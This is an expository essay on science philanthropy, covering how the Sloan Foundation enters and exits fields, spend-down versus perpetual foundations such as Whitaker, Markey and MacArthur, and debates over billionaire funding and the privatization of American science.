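Warren Weaver became a vice president of the Sloan Foundation after he retired from the Rockefeller Foundation in 1959. In the early 1960s Sloan stopped funding biomedical research, because the budget of the National Institutes of Health had almost quintupled in five years and Sloan's contribution had become minor. A decade earlier, at Rockefeller, Weaver had planned a similar withdrawal from American biology.

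### How Sloan enters and leaves a field

According to its *Grantmaking Strategy*, the Sloan Foundation wants to fund original projects with rigorous methods and a high expected return to society, for which money from government, companies or other foundations is "not yet widely available". "Yet" implies that others may fund such projects later. Sloan does not fund medical research or lobbying. It also avoids funding endowments and buildings, which makes it easier for Sloan to leave a field.

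A typical Sloan program lasts five to ten years. The foundation's website lists 20 completed programs, on subjects from synthetic biology to outsourcing. Programs change as new directors replace retiring ones, so a program's end does not always mean that someone else has filled the gap. Each program has a staff of three and gives $12 million to $15 million a year in 30 to 40 grants, or roughly $400,000 per grant.

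In the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *A Science Philanthropy Success Story*, Sloan program director Evan Michelson explained why Sloan had backed a survey of the sky although it had no other program in astronomy. He described two more practical tests. Sloan wanted to join early enough for its money to make a difference, and the project had to be small enough for Sloan's share to matter. If the survey had cost ten times as much, he said, Sloan might have stayed out.

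### The Sloan Digital Sky Survey

In the late 1980s the astrophysicist Jim Gunn proposed to map a large part of the sky with a new kind of digital camera. Most survey astronomers still used photographic plates, and whoever exposed a plate regarded it as their own. Gunn wanted one telescope to collect data for everybody, with the data stored in an archive that a computer could search.

Sloan began supporting the project in 1992. The first phase needed $25 million, and Sloan gave $8 million of it over three to four years. The camera malfunctioned, costs rose, and the survey itself did not start until 2000. Michelson said that the question in such cases is always how long a foundation should stay involved.

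It is not clear that any public agency had refused to pay. Neither Michelson nor Falk names one, and both describe the gap as astronomers' habit of collecting data for themselves. By its dedication in October 2000, the project had public money from NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the Japanese education ministry and Germany's Max Planck Society, according to SDSS's *Sloan Digital Sky Survey Dedication* (2000).

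Universities came to pay most of the cost. Each contributed about $1 million over five years, and by 2017 there were more than 54 of them. Although the survey later published all its data for free, universities had reason to join, because members could use the data for about a year before anyone else and had a say in what the telescope observed. The head start was valuable to scientists competing to publish first, and it delayed outsiders only briefly.

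Sloan made open data a condition of its support. Michael Blanton, who directed the survey's fourth phase, said the foundation had turned open data and diversity from "nice-to-haves" into "got-to-haves". By the end of 2017 scientists had used the data in more than 7,800 papers, most of them by people outside the project. *The Durability and Fragility of Knowledge Infrastructures* (2016) counts more than 10,000 papers by July 2016, but it includes any astronomy paper that mentioned the survey in its title or abstract.

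Sloan had spent about $60 million by 2017, in 2016 dollars, and it usually paid 20 to 25 percent of the cost of each phase. At that share, the whole survey had cost roughly $240 million to $300 million, or $31,000 to $38,000 for each of the 7,800 papers, not counting the salaries of the outside astronomers who wrote most of them. That is cheap for a telescope project. But digital cameras were already spreading, so astronomers would probably have made large digital surveys within some years without Sloan's money. Sloan's influence on who could use the data is clearer.

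The survey is also the main exception to Sloan's practice of leaving. In 2017 Sloan promised another $16 million toward a fifth phase, which would cost an estimated $60 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* (2017). By then the survey was famous and had dozens of paying members, so it no longer looked neglected. Sloan stayed partly because the survey carried its name. Michelson warned that a foundation should put its name on a project only if it is prepared to support the project for a long time or see it renamed. He also said that the Sloan name had made it harder to recruit other philanthropists.

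### The Census of Marine Life

In July 1996 the marine scientist Frederick Grassle visited Jesse Ausubel, a Sloan officer who also worked at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Grassle brought a National Research Council report he had helped write, which described how little anyone knew about the variety of life in the sea. Cressey (2010), in *Marine Biology*, reports that Grassle had been trying without success to interest government agencies. The two men agreed within an hour and a half to try something big.

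The Census of Marine Life ran from 2000 to 2010 and involved some 2,700 scientists from more than 80 countries. Sloan paid mainly to organize the census, funding committees, meetings, a secretariat and the planning of 14 field projects. Scientists then asked their own governments for ships and research money. Governments generally prefer to fund their own countries' researchers, and this arrangement let them do so within a worldwide plan.

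The Sloan Foundation's *Census of Marine Life* reports that Sloan spent about $78 million on the census and others spent more than $550 million, or about seven dollars for each dollar from Sloan. Sloan must have attracted less than that, because the total included in-kind contributions and the organizers deliberately built on surveys already under way. If half of the other money would have gone to marine research anyway, Sloan brought in about $3.50 for each dollar it spent.

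According to *Making Marine Life Count* (Williams, Ausubel and colleagues, 2010), the Census of Marine Life involved 540 expeditions and led to 2,600 papers and more than a thousand newly named species, with over 5,000 probable new species still unnamed. Ausubel admitted that the results on abundance, one of the three things the Census set out to measure, were weaker. Alan Longhurst, a retired marine biologist, called the whole effort "unfocused".

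Sloan had always said that it would stop funding the census after ten years, and it did. Most participants wanted a second census, but nobody had agreed to pay for one when the first ended. Some of the field projects continued in other forms.

The most important thing to hand over was OBIS, a database with tens of millions of records of where marine species live. In June 2009, before Sloan's money ran out, governments adopted it through UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), according to OBIS's *Governance*. Although Sloan had planned its exit and had a willing successor, the database was short of money for years. None of the proposals to replace Sloan's support had yet succeeded, according to an IOC workshop report from around that time. A grant from the National Science Foundation then kept the database running, according to Grantome, which collects grant records, but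 in a later paper the IOC was still asking governments to meet the database's "pressing financial needs". A significant increase in its basic funding appears only in a meeting report from UNESCO (2023).

### Microbes in buildings

Whereas the Census organized people who already considered themselves marine scientists, Sloan's program on the microbiology of buildings, which began in 2004, tried to create a field out of two groups that seldom met. Microbiologists had new methods for reading DNA but had mostly applied them to soil, oceans and bodies. Engineers studied air and moisture indoors but paid little attention to what was living there.

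Over 15 years Sloan spent $51 million on research, meetings, software and training. The program started slowly, and most of the research grants came after 2010. Sloan moved on from descriptive work years before it left the field. In March 2012 the program's director, Paula Olsiewski (2012), told scientists that Sloan would no longer pay for surveys of which microbes live in buildings. It now wanted studies that tested a hypothesis or compared the effects of building materials.

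According to the Sloan Foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment*, the program also aimed to attract federal money by showing agencies important gaps that they could fill. Mary Lasker had pursued public money through Congress, but Sloan does not lobby for legislation, so it had to rely on this kind of demonstration.

In *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* (2019), Hicks, Coil and colleagues tested whether a research community had formed. They identified 327 publications from the program and mapped which of the scientists had written papers together since 1999. They then did the same for 698 productive authors who had published in the same journals without Sloan's money. The funded scientists formed a more tightly connected network. For example, if two of them had each written papers with the same third person, they were more likely than the comparison authors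 to have written together.

This is only moderate evidence of success. Most of the funded scientists entered the analysis because they had written at least two of the program's papers, which made links among them likely from the start. Hicks and his colleagues also worked at the University of California, Davis, which had received seven of the grants. They could not measure the program's central aim, collaboration between microbiologists and building scientists, because only 30 of the 80 researchers they asked replied and they could not classify the rest.

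In 2017 Sloan gave a last $1 million to a center at the University of Oregon that it had helped to found in 2010, partly to give the center time to find other funding. Five years later the National Science Foundation awarded $26 million over five years to a new center on microbes in buildings, according to Work in Mind's *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings* (2022). That is $5.2 million a year, compared with Sloan's average of $3.4 million. It looks like the outcome Sloan had hoped for, although the pandemic had also given people a reason to care about indoor air, and one large center is not a permanent federal program.

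### Neglected ideas and rejected ones

A topic may lack public money because no agency is responsible for it, or because reviewers judged it weak. Falk uses the first explanation for interdisciplinary research, and it also fits the microbiology of buildings well. Which explanation fits the Census is less clear. In *Review of World Ocean Census*, the oceanographer Greene (2010) guessed that some of its projects would never have survived peer review at the National Science Foundation. But he called others "game changers", and thought that scientists propose more conservative projects when money is scarce.

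Sloan sends promising proposals to outside experts. For the fifth phase of the Sky Survey, it obtained 12 reviews with over 50 pages of comments. Review alone may not be enough, because a funder that fills gaps needs to know why a gap exists before it judges the proposals. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unfunded proposals are excellent, and that reviewers approve 80 percent of the excellent ones and 20 percent of the others. They will approve 8 excellent proposals and 18 others, so less than a third of the grants will go to excellent work. If Sloan searches only where agencies have some bureaucratic reason not to fund work, and 40 of every 100 proposals there are excellent, the same reviewers will approve 32 excellent proposals and 12 others, so nearly three quarters of the grants will go to excellent work.

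The National Research Council, which advises the government, described the gap in marine biology a year before Grassle met Ausubel, so small funders do not necessarily see gaps that governments miss. Sloan's advantage was that one officer could act on the report without first deciding whose job it was. The same informality makes access uneven. Grassle could walk into Ausubel's office, but Sloan considers full proposals only by invitation, and some of its programs do not accept even unsolicited letters.

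Falk warned in 2020 that foundations have to resist funding only the ideas that reflect philanthropists' own interests. He said Sloan does this by choosing what to fund together with the scientists it serves. This guards against a donor's whims, but scientists have interests too, and few will advise a funder to leave their field. Falk also said that, in his experience, trustees "often love risky things that are guaranteed to succeed".

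The donor's interests still influence the Sloan Foundation. Its staff still ask what "Mr. Sloan" would have valued, and it has kept funding economics, his first interest, despite its limits on the length of programs. The Sloan Foundation (2026) describes itself as the largest private funder of rigorous, objective economic research, with 160 active grants worth over $75 million. It supported behavioral economics from 1985 to 1989, when the subject was new. Inside Philanthropy's *After Nearly a Century Funding Science, the Sloan Foundation Is Searching* (2023) reports that the foundation had recently increased its spending on behavioral economics again, long after the subject had become respectable. This support may still be worthwhile, but the foundation can no longer justify it by saying the subject is neglected.

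### When the public budget shrinks

Filling gaps works only if someone else pays for most of the field. In June 2025, when deep federal cuts were threatening American science, Falk said that a funder looking for openings has "to have a landscape", and that it had become harder to know what the landscape would be in five years. Sloan could not make up for the cuts, because its annual giving equals about 0.2 percent of federal spending on basic research.

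Cuts also make Sloan's main criterion less useful. If good projects everywhere lose their grants, money is no longer widely available for any of them, and Sloan cannot use the criterion to choose among them. Sloan also finds it harder to leave a field, since a program like the one on buildings depends on a federal agency to take over.

Falk chose to keep Sloan's giving at a sustainable rate, so that its staff could do as much in 25 or 30 years as they can now. The case for spending more now is that research groups are hard to rebuild once they break up. But even if Sloan doubled its giving for a few years, it could save only a few groups, and it would have less for whatever government agencies neglect later.

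Under Falk's successor, Stacie Bloom, Sloan seems to have kept the same strategy. In December 2026 it still described its work as research, access to higher education, technology for researchers and public engagement with science, and it had just hired a new director for economics. The agencies may change more than Sloan does. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announced that the National Science Foundation would emphasize multidisciplinary research and early-career scientists more. That would take it into two of the gaps where Sloan has worked longest.

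## Spending down, lasting forever and leaving a field

How long a foundation lasts and how long it stays in one field are separate decisions. The Sloan Foundation plans to last indefinitely but ends most of its programs within ten years. A spend-down foundation, which plans to give away all its capital by a set date, may support a single field until it closes. In both cases, grantees lose their funding and need another funder to take over.

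### Rosenwald's case against perpetual endowments

In an April 1928 letter, Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told the trustees of his fund to spend all its money, then about $20 million, within 25 years of his death. He defended the decision in 1929 in articles for the Saturday Evening Post and the Atlantic Monthly. His grandson Peter Ascoli quotes the letter and summarizes both articles in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*.

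Rosenwald objected to what he called perpetuities, endowments whose trustees may spend only the income. He thought that trustees of large funds hoarded capital, that organizations without an end date almost always became bureaucratic, and that later generations would provide for their own needs. He also collected examples of gifts that had outlived their purpose. Bryan Mullanphy had left money in St. Louis for travelers stranded on their way west by covered wagon. After the railroad came, the money sat unused because the terms of the gift allowed no other purpose.

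The Mullanphy example is an argument against narrow terms rather than against long-lived foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's broad charter let it move from hookworm to molecular biology and then to wheat. Rosenwald's complaint about bureaucracy does concern a foundation's age, but the evidence for it is mostly the opinion of insiders such as Waldemar Nielsen, who thought decay was common in old foundations. Rosenwald's advice to other donors was milder than his own example. He wanted trustees to be free to spend 5 or 10 percent of the capital in any year, on top of the income, if they found a good use for it.

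Rosenwald's fund closed in 1948, sixteen years after his death and nine years before its deadline. It had nearly failed much earlier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* reports that its assets reached $40 million just before the crash of 1929. The fund held only Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share to $10. A perpetual foundation with the same investments would have lost as much, but with no closing date it could have cut its grants and waited longer for prices to recover.

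Few donors copied Rosenwald, and Ascoli concedes that the crusade had little lasting effect. In 1969 Representative Wright Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed closing new foundations 25 years after the donor's death, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A 1998 study of the debate for the Capital Research Center favored the same 25-year limit, but as the donor's choice rather than a legal requirement.

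### The case for lasting

Defenders of perpetuity can argue from Rosenwald's own premise that nobody can predict what later generations will need, which is a reason to keep some money for problems nobody has noticed yet. John D. Rockefeller died in 1937, so Rosenwald's rule would have closed the Rockefeller Foundation by 1962, a year before Norman Borlaug took semi-dwarf wheat to India. The foundation also could not have started its rice biotechnology program in 1984. But it would have had more to spend before 1962, and nobody knows what that would have achieved.

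A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, told Rosenwald he was less sure than Rosenwald was that future generations would be as generous as their own. A perpetual foundation insures against a decline in giving, and against a government that stops paying for something it used to support.

### Giving now or investing

The financial side of the argument depends on two rates. Money that a foundation invests grows, but the good it can buy may become more expensive, because the best opportunities go first or because other funders take them. Let r be the yearly return after inflation, p the share of capital the foundation gives away each year, and g the yearly rise in the cost of achieving the same result. The total good that a perpetual foundation does, compared with giving away everything at once, is

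V = p ÷ [1 − (1 + r)(1 − p) ÷ (1 + g)]

The formula holds as long as each year's grants, adjusted for rising costs, are worth less than the previous year's. Suppose the foundation earns 5 percent a year and gives away 5 percent at the start of each year. If costs rise by 10 percent a year, V = 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9975 ÷ 1.10) = 0.54, so the perpetual foundation does about half as much good as one that gives everything immediately.

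In the table, 100 represents the good done by giving everything at once. The middle column is for a foundation that spends all its money in fifteen equal yearly payments.

| Yearly rise in costs | All at once | Over 15 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 120 | 227 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 77 | 54 |

When costs rise as fast as investments grow, the timing of a foundation's spending makes no difference. When costs rise more slowly, waiting is better in the long run. If costs rise at 2 percent, a perpetual foundation needs 27 yearly payments to catch up with one that gave everything away at the start, and its trustees have to choose well throughout.

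Nobody can measure g in advance. It is probably high in a young field, where the first grants train the people who will teach the rest of the field and government money may soon arrive. It can also be negative, if research by others makes later grants more effective. A small field can't absorb a whole endowment in one year without waste, so the first column is mainly useful for comparison.

### The Whitaker Foundation

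Uncas Whitaker was an engineer who built AMP, a maker of electrical connectors, into an international company. He died in 1975, and he and his wife left $131 million for a foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), the will said only that the foundation should "improve people's lives". But Whitaker had funded medical engineering during his lifetime. The founding papers also suggested spending the endowment within 40 years of his death.

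His family and their advisers chose biomedical engineering, which then had trouble finding any sponsor because, like the microbiology of buildings, it didn't fit clearly within any one institution's responsibilities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* reports that NIH regularly turned down proposals with a lot of engineering in them because it considered them a matter for the National Science Foundation, which thought that proposals with a lot of medicine belonged at NIH.

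The foundation's governing committee began to discuss closing in 1990 and a year later chose 2006 as the date. It wanted to honor Whitaker's wishes and avoid the drift it had seen at older foundations. G. Burtt Holmes, the chairman when the foundation closed, also said that the field had been close to important discoveries and that only "massive spending" could make up for the shortage of interdisciplinary grants. In the calculation above, he was in effect assuming a high g.

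*A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports that the foundation's spending rose to $70 million a year. At the usual payout of 5 percent, that would have required an endowment of $1.4 billion. The stock market boom of the 1990s helped a great deal, and for a time the foundation could fund nearly every highly rated proposal. As the end approached, it moved its money into corporate bonds and then Treasury bonds, so that a crash could not stop it from keeping its promises. By 2006 it had awarded $825 million, more than six times the original bequest, including over $700 million for biomedical engineering.

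Much of the money paid for people whom universities would continue to employ. *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023) counts grants to 1,500 junior faculty members, 400 graduate fellowships and 110 awards of $1 million each for hiring professors. To receive the largest awards, a university had to set up a department within its engineering school and develop an undergraduate curriculum. The foundation also asked universities to match its money or come close. Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering* reports that the university received $14 million in 2001 and added $18 million of its own. The money helped pay for a building and twelve new faculty members. A university that has spent that much on a department is unlikely to close it when the donor leaves.

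From the mid-1990s, Whitaker's officers looked for other funders, and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute both began making grants in the field. The most important successor was a public one, the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, created within NIH by a law President Clinton signed on December 29, 2000. Miller and colleagues think Whitaker's work probably led to the institute. That is plausible, though Congress was doubling NIH's budget at the time and could afford a new institute. In 2006 the institute expected to award $270 million in grants, almost four times what Whitaker had been spending each year.

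Some scientists were still worried. Raimond Winslow of Johns Hopkins told the Washington Examiner (*Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*) that NIH money alone could not sustain the field, and the new institute's budget had just dipped slightly. Young researchers had the most to lose, because a federal institute could take over the field's budget without funding the early work that produces a researcher's first data. Darrell Irvine, who received one of Whitaker's last research grants in 2003, told Bloom that NIH would almost certainly have refused him because he had so little data. He expected to be able to get federal money once he had results from the Whitaker grant.

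The feared collapse does not seem to have happened. The number of biomedical engineering departments rose from 22 in the early 1990s to about 80. By 2024, biophotonics, the use of light in biology and medicine, had research support from 24 parts of NIH. The institute created in 2000 made 73 of the grants, worth $29 million, according to *NIH funding in the biophotonics community*. Biophotonics is only one branch of the field, but it no longer depends on a single sponsor.

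It is harder to say how much of this Whitaker caused. Most published results are counts from the foundation's own history, such as more than 200 products and 100 companies from the engineers it supported. Nobody compared these engineers with similar ones who had no Whitaker grant. Shu Chien, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, said that the field would have needed another 20 years without Whitaker, but he had led one of the first two programs to win a large award. Universities without Whitaker money also opened departments. The foundation's president saw this as a spillover from its grants, but the field could equally have been growing anyway.

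### The Markey Trust

The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust, funded by a racehorse breeder's estate, spent over $500 million on basic biomedical research and closed in 1997. Markey's will limited it to fifteen years. The trust is a useful comparison because it left a better record of what evaluators can and cannot find.

NIH already paid for most biomedical research, so the trust did not have to build a field. Its trustees looked for needs that federal grants met poorly. They gave 113 young scientists, called Markey Scholars, up to three years of support as postdoctoral researchers and five more as faculty members. They also made 92 larger grants to research programs, worth about $325 million in all, and asked for very little paperwork.

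The closing date affected what the trust could support. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the trustees had ended the scholars program after seven rounds, depriving young scientists of a major source of money. An award could run for eight years, so a trust that had to close in 1997 could hardly keep making new ones. The program grants became smaller and more numerous toward the end, partly because money was running out. Grantees knew from the beginning that they could not renew their grants.

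Near the end, the trustees asked the National Academies for an independent evaluation. Its committee compared the scholars with applicants who had narrowly missed an award, a comparison that Sloan's fellowships lack. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Lucille P. Markey Trust Programs in the Biological Sciences* reports that every scholar who stayed in academia had tenure, compared with 63 percent of the top-ranked runners-up. Sixty percent of the scholars were at leading universities, compared with 24 percent of those runners-up. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) reports that the committee could not tell how much of the difference came from the money and how much from the selectors picking better scientists.

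The committee could do much less with the larger program grants, so about $325 million of grants have no reliable evaluation. The National Research Council's *Funding Biomedical Research Programs* (2006) explains that the trustees had decided on an evaluation late, grantees had reported their progress in whatever form they liked, and no comparison group existed. At one institution, everybody who knew about the grant had left. The committee recommended that funders plan evaluations from the start, but acknowledged that this would mean more of the bureaucracy that Markey's grantees had been glad to avoid.

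### MacArthur and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago foundation with no closing date, had paid for work on international security since 1984. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons. It estimated that it was supplying about 45 percent of the philanthropic money for nongovernmental groups in the field.

The MacArthur Foundation's decision to leave the nuclear field came out of its "Big Bets" program, a set of large efforts, each with a time limit and a review halfway through. The nuclear bet aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, which made that goal much harder to reach. The foundation wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within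 the time it had allowed.

The outside review behind this judgment examined the foundation's strategy on bomb materials, not its nuclear grants in general. Missing the target was a good reason to end that strategy but a weak reason to leave the whole field. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called the decision puzzling. The association was a grantee, so it had an obvious interest in the decision, but its criticism was reasonable.

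MacArthur gave almost three years' notice before leaving, committed $30 million to closing grants between 2021 and 2023, and tried to interest other donors. It had given $104 million to 87 organizations since 2014, or roughly $15 million a year. If it supplied 45 percent of the total in those years, all donors together gave only about $33 million a year.

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new funders such as Longview, which advises large donors. On the rough figures above, that is about a seventh of the field's philanthropic money. Toma thought filling the gap would not be enough, because nuclear security had been badly neglected before MacArthur left.

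Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the fear of nuclear war returned while the MacArthur Foundation was making its last grants. An evaluation of those grants, which the foundation published, found "some notable successes" in bringing new people into the field and linking it with work on climate change. It also found that the program had ended "at a sensitive moment".

### What made leaving easier

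Advance notice helped grantees in all three cases, but only to the extent that they could find other funders. Whitaker began announcing its plans in the second half of the 1990s, Markey's grantees knew the end date from the start, and MacArthur's had less than three years' notice. Even ten years' notice would not have produced a second donor of MacArthur's size in so small a field.

Having a successor to take over the funding made more difference. The bioengineering institute opened more than five years before Whitaker closed, so researchers had time to move from one funder to the other. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations also brought in governments to pay for the international crop centers while both foundations were still members. Nuclear policy groups have no obvious replacement funder. Many of them criticize their own governments' weapons policies, which makes public money awkward for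 both sides.

Whitaker also left behind posts that no longer depended on grants. After 2006, universities paid the salaries of the professors it had funded, and students' tuition helped support the departments. MacArthur gave most of its money to independent organizations, which have to raise funds again every few years. Some funders could endow posts in a field made up of such organizations, but that takes more money up front and commits it to people and subjects that may go out of date, which was Rosenwald's original complaint.

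An independent evaluation mainly helps later funders. It does little for the field a foundation is leaving, though it can protect that field from a hasty exit if the evaluators examine the work the trustees are thinking of ending. MacArthur had an outside review but drew a broader conclusion than the review supported. Whitaker handled its exit best of the three, though it had the weakest evidence about what its grants had achieved.

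Luck and money also affect how strong a field a foundation leaves. Whitaker's investments rose through the 1990s, while Congress was expanding NIH. A foundation that did the same things during federal cuts might leave a much weaker field.

### Gates, Good Ventures and the pressure to give faster

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close by December 31, 2045. The earlier plan was to close within 20 years of his death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter*. Gates said he would give the foundation 99 percent of his remaining fortune, then worth about $107 billion (Beaty, 2025, *Bill Gates pledges his remaining fortune to the Gates Foundation*).

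Bill Gates expects the Gates Foundation to spend more than $200 billion by 2045, twice what it gave in its first 25 years. Its annual budget has since reached $9 billion, and the foundation plans to keep it there. Twenty years at $9 billion comes to $180 billion, but if the budget rises by 2 percent a year with inflation, the total is about $219 billion. The foundation could therefore reach its target with a budget that hardly grows in real terms.

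The foundation's aims differ in how much they will depend on other funders after it closes in 2045. If it has helped wipe out a disease by then, nobody will have to pay to treat it. But preventing the deaths of mothers and babies requires vaccines, midwives and clinics every year, and someone else will have to pay for them. Twenty years is ample notice, but the governments that would be the obvious successors are now cutting their aid.

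Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has no public closing date, but it aims to spend most or all of its money before the couple die, according to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that they were approaching "a spend-down rate". The couple have put another $10 billion into the foundation, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025).

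Such a plan can mean very different rates of giving. A foundation that earns 5 percent a year after inflation can give away 4.8 percent of its original capital every year forever, 5.6 percent if it closes after 40 years, or 7.6 percent if it closes after 20. Tuna was 25 in 2010 and could easily live past 2060, so her foundation could spend everything within her lifetime without giving much faster than a permanent foundation would. Her foundation's grantees, including those in AI safety, know that the money is meant to run out but not when.

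Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026 have given perpetual foundations a reason to give faster too. In March 2025 MacArthur promised to give at least 6 percent of its endowment a year, according to Wikipedia's *MacArthur Foundation*. Its president, John Palfrey, noted that its grantees got 12 percent of their funding from government. Moving from 5 to 6 percent immediately increases giving by a fifth. If the foundation earns 5 percent after inflation and keeps the 6 percent rate permanently, its capital shrinks, and after about 17 years it gives less each year than if it had stayed at 5 percent. Three years at 6 percent would leave its capital only about 3 percent smaller than three years at 5 percent.

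## Billionaire science funding since 2000 and the charge of privatization

Private donors had become prominent in American science again by the time of the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026. Since about 2000, people who grew rich from software, computer chips and finance have paid for laboratories, telescopes and research ships. Critics call this the privatization of science. The federal government still pays for half of the research at universities and nonprofit institutes, so the dispute is mainly about how much influence the donors' money buys.

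### New fortunes and new methods

In *Why Philanthropy Is America's Unique Research Advantage* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Robert Conn counts 66 American billionaires in 1990 and 613 in 2021. Their combined wealth grew from about $240 billion to $4.18 trillion, more than eightfold after adjusting for inflation. Conn attributes the growth partly to changes in tax and pension law around 1980 and partly to software companies, which needed so little outside capital that their founders could keep much of the stock. In 2010 Bill and Melinda Gates and the investor Warren Buffett began asking billionaires to pledge most of their wealth to charity.

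Some of the new donors built their own institutes. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $500 million to a brain institute in Seattle. The foundation of James Simons, a hedge fund manager, runs the Flatiron Institute in New York, where scientists develop computational methods. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, hired more than 140 people to build software alongside biologists, according to Kastner, a former president of the Science Philanthropy Alliance. These are operating programs like the Rockefeller Foundation's old health division, and they can assign engineers to a shared task for years. Fred Kavli, who made his money in technology and real estate, preferred to set up institutes inside universities such as Yale and Columbia.

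Other donors backed individual researchers. Larry Ellison of Oracle gave about half a billion dollars to science, and his medical foundation supported hundreds of biologists. The Simons Foundation gives selected mathematicians and scientists five years of support, renewable for another five, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does.

Donors also paid for large scientific instruments. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, gave $200 million toward the Thirty Meter Telescope in Hawaii, but protesters blocked construction in 2015 and 2019, and the telescope is still unbuilt. Eric Schmidt of Google and his wife Wendy spent more than $100 million on an ocean institute that lets scientists use its ship for free. A fund led by Charles and Lisa Simonyi paid for early work on a large survey telescope. Kastner says the telescope was then too risky for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The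 NSF and the Department of Energy later joined the project.

### A drug for cystic fibrosis

Many wealthy families gave to research on a disease they knew from experience. Cystic fibrosis, in which a faulty gene clogs the lungs and pancreas with thick mucus, affects about 30,000 Americans, too few to interest most drug companies. Around 2000, rich donors began making large gifts to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a public charity. The foundation raised more than $250 million and used the money to get companies and university laboratories to work together on treatments, according to The New York Times' *Billionaires With Big Ideas Are Privatizing American Science* (2014).

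In early 2012 the first drug for an underlying cause of the disease reached the market. It worked for the 4 percent of American patients with one particular mutation, about 1,200 people, so the $250 million the foundation had raised from donors came to roughly $208,000 for each patient the drug could help. In 2019 the same company released a combination of drugs suitable for about 90 percent of patients, or 27,000 people, which lowered the figure to about $9,300 each. The foundation also sold its royalty rights in 2014 for $3.3 billion, 13 times what it had raised.

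Few medical gifts have turned out this well, but the donors did not pay for everything. Scientists had found the gene in 1989, partly with federal money. The company bore much of the cost of development and charged about $300,000 a year for the first drug, which insurers and public programs mostly paid. The donors made a rare disease worth a company's attention years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

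### Why foundations formed the Science Philanthropy Alliance

Some established science funders worried that the new money was going to medicine and other popular subjects while federal support for basic research declined. Six of them (the Sloan, Moore, Kavli and Simons foundations, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Research Corporation for Science Advancement) created the Science Philanthropy Alliance to interest more donors in basic science. The Alliance's publications give both 2012 and 2014 as its founding year, while Conn gives 2013.

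In 2013 the coalition announced a campaign to double private spending on basic research to $5 billion a year within a decade. The Alliance mainly gives advice. It introduces donors to scientists and encourages new foundations to appoint scientific advisory boards. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *A Decade of Discovery* reports that the organization influenced more than $4 billion in new funding over ten years. That averages about $400 million a year, well short of the extra $2.5 billion a year it had hoped for. Some of the donors it advised would probably have given anyway.

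### The charge of privatization

William Broad's March 2014 article in the New York Times made the privatization charge widely known. By his figures, federal spending on basic research fell from about $40 billion in 2009 to $30 billion in 2013. The 2009 figure included economic stimulus money, so the comparison exaggerates the decline, but laboratories were closing and scientists were losing their jobs.

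Broad reported a fear that rich people's tastes were replacing national priorities and expert review. Steven Edwards, a policy analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said that science was increasingly following "the particular preferences of individuals with huge amounts of money". Critics also thought that donors enriched elite universities, favored research on diseases that mainly affect white people, and gave politicians an excuse to cut public budgets.

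Donors could also influence how the government spent its money. Scientists from the Allen and Kavli institutes helped plan the $100 million federal project to study the brain that President Obama announced in 2013. Foundations have long hoped that governments would adopt their ideas, so this could be seen as a success, but people who think donors should not set public priorities could see it as an intrusion.

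### Which fields donors choose

Murray compared gifts of more than $10 million to universities between 2005 and 2011 with federal research money in 2008:

| Field | Share of large gifts | Share of federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 57% | 35% |
| Life sciences | 15% | 26% |
| Engineering and architecture | 12% | 15% |
| Social science | 8% | 5% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computer science | 4% | 14% |
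| Energy and environment | 4% | 6% |

These figures support the complaint that donors favor medicine over basic science, but not another complaint in Broad's article, that donors were neglecting basic research for environmental studies and space exploration. The environment and the physical sciences, which include astronomy, received smaller shares of large gifts than of government funding. But the data omit independent medical centers and the donors' own institutes, so they exclude much of what Allen and the Schmidts paid for.

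Murray concluded that donors mostly give to fields that already have plenty of federal money and rarely look for neglected ones. This weakens the privatization charge, because donors who follow the government's pattern of funding do not distort it much. It also weakens the usual defense of science philanthropy, that donors pay for what the government neglects.

The Science Philanthropy Alliance's surveys of universities show the same pattern. *Private Funding for discovery science Research at U.S. Universities and Colleges* (2016) reports that the life sciences received 47 percent of private money for basic research in 2015, the physical sciences 7 percent and mathematics 2 percent. Inside Philanthropy's *Survey* gives the life sciences 87 percent for 2017. Most of this apparent increase is because the 2015 percentages also covered engineering, business and other subjects. Without those,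 the life sciences' share in 2015 was already about 84 percent.

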